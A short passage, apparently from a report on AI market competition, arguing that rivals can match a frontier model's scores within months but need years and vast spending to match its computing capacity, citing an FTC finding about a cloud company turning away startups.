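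Competitors need much longer to match a company's computing capacity than its model. They can equal a public model's scores in several months, but a gigawatt site takes 1 to 3.6 years to build. The FTC also found that a cloud company was turning away startups that could not sign long contracts. An entrant with a good algorithm might train one strong model on rented chips for a few hundred million dollars. To stay at the frontier, it would also need enough computing capacity to run thousands of experiments and serve its customers, when Anthropic alone was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter.
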